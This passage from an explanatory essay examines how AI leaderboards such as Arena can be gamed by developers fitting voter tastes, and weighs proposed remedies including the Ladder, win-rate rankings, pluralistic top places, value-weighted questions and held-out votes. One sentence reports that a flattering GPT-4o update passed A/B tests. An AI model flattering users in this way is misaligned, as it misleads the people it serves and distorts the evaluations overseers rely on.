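*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes publishing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again, so it learns nothing from small, lucky gains. For example, if a developer's best rating is 1480 and the margin is 10, a variant that measures 1486 is reported as 1480. One that measures 1493 is reported as 1490, because the method also rounds the scores it releases.

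The number of clear improvements is limited, so even thousands of submissions can reveal only a little information about the test sample. In the worst case, the error of Kaggle's method grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows far more slowly, with a power of the logarithm. When Blum and Hardt attacked both methods, Kaggle's quickly lost accuracy and the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. On real submissions from a finished Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two methods produced nearly the same leaderboard.

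An arena could apply the Ladder to private tests, but it would do less good there, because the Ladder protects a fixed sample from overuse and an arena keeps collecting new votes. A model that has learned voters' tastes also scores higher on new votes, so it passes the Ladder's margin without overfitting to a fixed sample. Developers on Arena can also get conversations and votes, which reveal far more than a score does, so hiding small changes in the score would accomplish very little.

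### Changing what the ranking rewards

Leaderboards could also combine results differently, so that pleasing the average voter is no longer the only way to do well. Two examples are style control and Donahue and Raghavan's weighted win rate.

For fixed tests, the formula that combines task scores into a ranking strongly affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. In a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores, and 22 if it averaged each model's win rate against the others. A very high score on a few tasks can raise an average a lot, but a win rate counts only how many rivals the model beats.

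An arena's ratings already put models in roughly the order of their average win rates, so an arena can't gain much by ranking on average win rate instead. Training on votes also differs from cheating task by task, because it improves a model's appeal on most prompts at once. In Donahue and Raghavan's theory, average win rate can favour generalists over specialists, so the formula that is hardest to rig may give developers more reason to build similar models.

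*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single ranking but ensures that its top places represent every large group of users. Suppose that 60% of users rank six models from A to F, and the other 40% rank them from F to A. The Bradley-Terry model puts A, B and C in the top three, although 40% of users prefer F to all of them. Haghtalab and colleagues require that, for any $k$, no more than about $1/k$ of users prefer the same omitted model to every model in the top $k$. The 40% minority exceeds the limit of about a third for a top three, so the top three should include a model that the minority likes.

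This could weaken the pull towards one style, because a developer could reach the top five by serving a fifth or a quarter of users very well. The researchers simulated users from Arena votes on 20 models, treating the 20 largest prompt categories as groups. The ordinary ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five when users within a group had similar tastes, and for the top five when their tastes varied moderately. The new methods satisfied the rule at every cutoff.

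The proof gives a much weaker result than the simulation. For a complete ranking, it guarantees only that the share of dissatisfied users is at most about $64/k$, which is above 100% for a top ten and so guarantees nothing there. The method also needs several votes from each user, with the arena choosing each new pair based on that user's earlier votes. Vote totals for each pair of models can't replace these individual voting records, because very different groups of users can produce identical totals. Most of an arena's value comes from casual visitors, and those who vote only once can't provide the series of votes the method needs.

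Separate rankings are easier to collect. The Prompt-to-Leaderboard method of Frick and colleagues goes furthest, rating models separately for every prompt. If buyers used such rankings, a developer could benefit from being the best at one kind of work. However, splitting the votes leaves fewer for each ranking, and Hays and colleagues found in simulations that near-copies gain most where votes are scarce. Prompt-to-Leaderboard reduces the shortage by learning from similar prompts, but its ratings are then predictions, which can be wrong for unusual requests.

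### Weighting questions by their value

A leaderboard could also give some questions more weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, derive the weights that would lead a developer to do the most social good after allowing for its costs. For a single question, the best weight is

$$v = \frac{w\,x}{x + r s}$$

where $w$ is the social value of doing better on it, $x$ is how easily effort improves the result, $s$ is the noise in the result and $r$ is the developer's aversion to risk. With $w$ and $r$ both 1, a question with $x=4$ and $s=1$ gets a weight of 0.8. If $x=1$ and $s=4$, the weight is 0.2, because encouraging effort there would mostly expose the developer to chance.

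Haupt and colleagues used these three properties to audit common benchmarks. They measured social value using a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Few benchmark questions tested activities that workers wanted improved, and mathematics questions did particularly badly on this measure. The researchers stress that workers' wishes leave out consumers, science and safety, so the result doesn't show that mathematics has little social value. They also measured improvability and noise on small models, which may not resemble the best current ones.

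An arena could apply the idea by weighting categories of prompt, which now count roughly according to how often visitors ask about them. Someone would have to decide which categories matter, and developers would surely dispute the choice. A deeper problem in the feedback loop is that the formula treats every point gained on a question as equally valuable, whether the gain comes from better reasoning or better formatting. Votes that are easy to win through style would look highly "improvable" and could get more weight.

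### Separate votes for training and ranking

An arena could share one part of its votes with developers and use only the rest to rank models. Kaggle similarly scores competitors on one part of the test data during a competition, then decides the final order on another part that gave them no feedback.

Separating the votes developers use for training and private testing from the votes that set ratings would stop a model from gaining by memorising prompts or votes that later count towards its rating. It would also remove the luck that private testing adds to a score. But if both sets of votes come from the same kind of visitor, a model that learns to please one group of voters will also please the other. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its A/B tests in a similar way.

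Weakening the loop itself would require ranking votes of a different kind from those used to train reward models. They could come from specialists who check the facts, or from people who have used a model for a month, but such judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Even just keeping the two sets of votes separate would make the ranking less precise. Withholding half the votes from the ranking would widen a margin of error of 6 points to about 8.5.

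Arena doesn't appear to separate its votes in this way. It tells visitors that their votes directly shape the rankings, and that it may share their conversations in public datasets and in private evaluations with developers. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena defended the sharing by saying that helping models to satisfy millions of people is "a positive thing". That is a reasonable aim for a product, but it isn't a reason to use the same votes to grade the resulting models.

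An arena could easily measure how much sharing data matters by keeping a random tenth of its visitors out of all shared data and calculating a second set of ratings from their votes. If models did noticeably worse with these visitors, developers would be fitting the particular data they had received. If there were no difference, models might still be fitted to the tastes of the arena's visitors in general, and the arena would need a different kind of judge to measure that.

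### What live leaderboards have tried

The changes already running on live leaderboards are mostly the simpler ones.

| Change | Furthest it has got |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for style | default on Arena's text leaderboard and Compar:IA |
| Separate tables for kinds of prompt | live on Arena |
| Requiring the tested and released models to match | live on Arena |
| Hiding part of the test data until the end | live on Kaggle |
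| Ratings for each prompt | entered in Arena as a router |
| The Ladder | replay of a finished Kaggle competition |
| Common tuning before a test | experiments on open-weight models |
| Developers ranking their own models | simulations based on Arena's ratings |
| Top places that represent large groups | simulations based on Arena's votes |
| Weights based on value and improvability | audit of existing benchmarks |

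Self-ranking has a precedent outside AI leaderboards. Hays and colleagues note that ICML, a machine-learning conference, has used a related method in which authors rank their own papers to help correct noisy reviews.

Running a rule on a live leaderboard doesn't show that it weakened the loop. Arena could learn more by introducing changes on one leaderboard at a time and comparing how models develop on that leaderboard and on the others. It already makes some changes to single leaderboards. In October 2026, for example, its agent leaderboard began using an AI judge instead of a set of simple rules to detect failed commands.

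### When developers pay the evaluator

Arena's customers include the developers it ranks, and some of the proposals would affect its income more than others. Requiring tested and released models to match would cost Arena little. A cap on variants could reduce sales, because customers pay by use. Withholding votes or reporting only clear improvements would make its main product less informative. An evaluator in this position has a financial reason to prefer rules that make the ranking look fair over rules that limit what developers learn.

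Arena's choices so far fit that pattern, since it adopted rules on disclosure but set no fixed limit on variants. But money may not have been the reason, because Arena was already defending unlimited testing in spring 2025, months before it began to sell evaluations. It also has a strong interest in being trusted, since developers would value its voters' feedback less if nobody believed the ranking.

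Separation would be especially awkward for Arena now that it trains models itself. One of the image generators it trained on votes it had collected reached second place on its leaderboard, so Arena was supplying the training data, building a competing model and running the leaderboard.

An outside body could hold the reserved votes and publish the second set of ratings, and Arena could still sell feedback from the rest. Another option is a publicly funded arena like Compar:IA, which the French government runs. The government could withhold votes from developers without losing sales, but taxpayers would have to pay to collect them.
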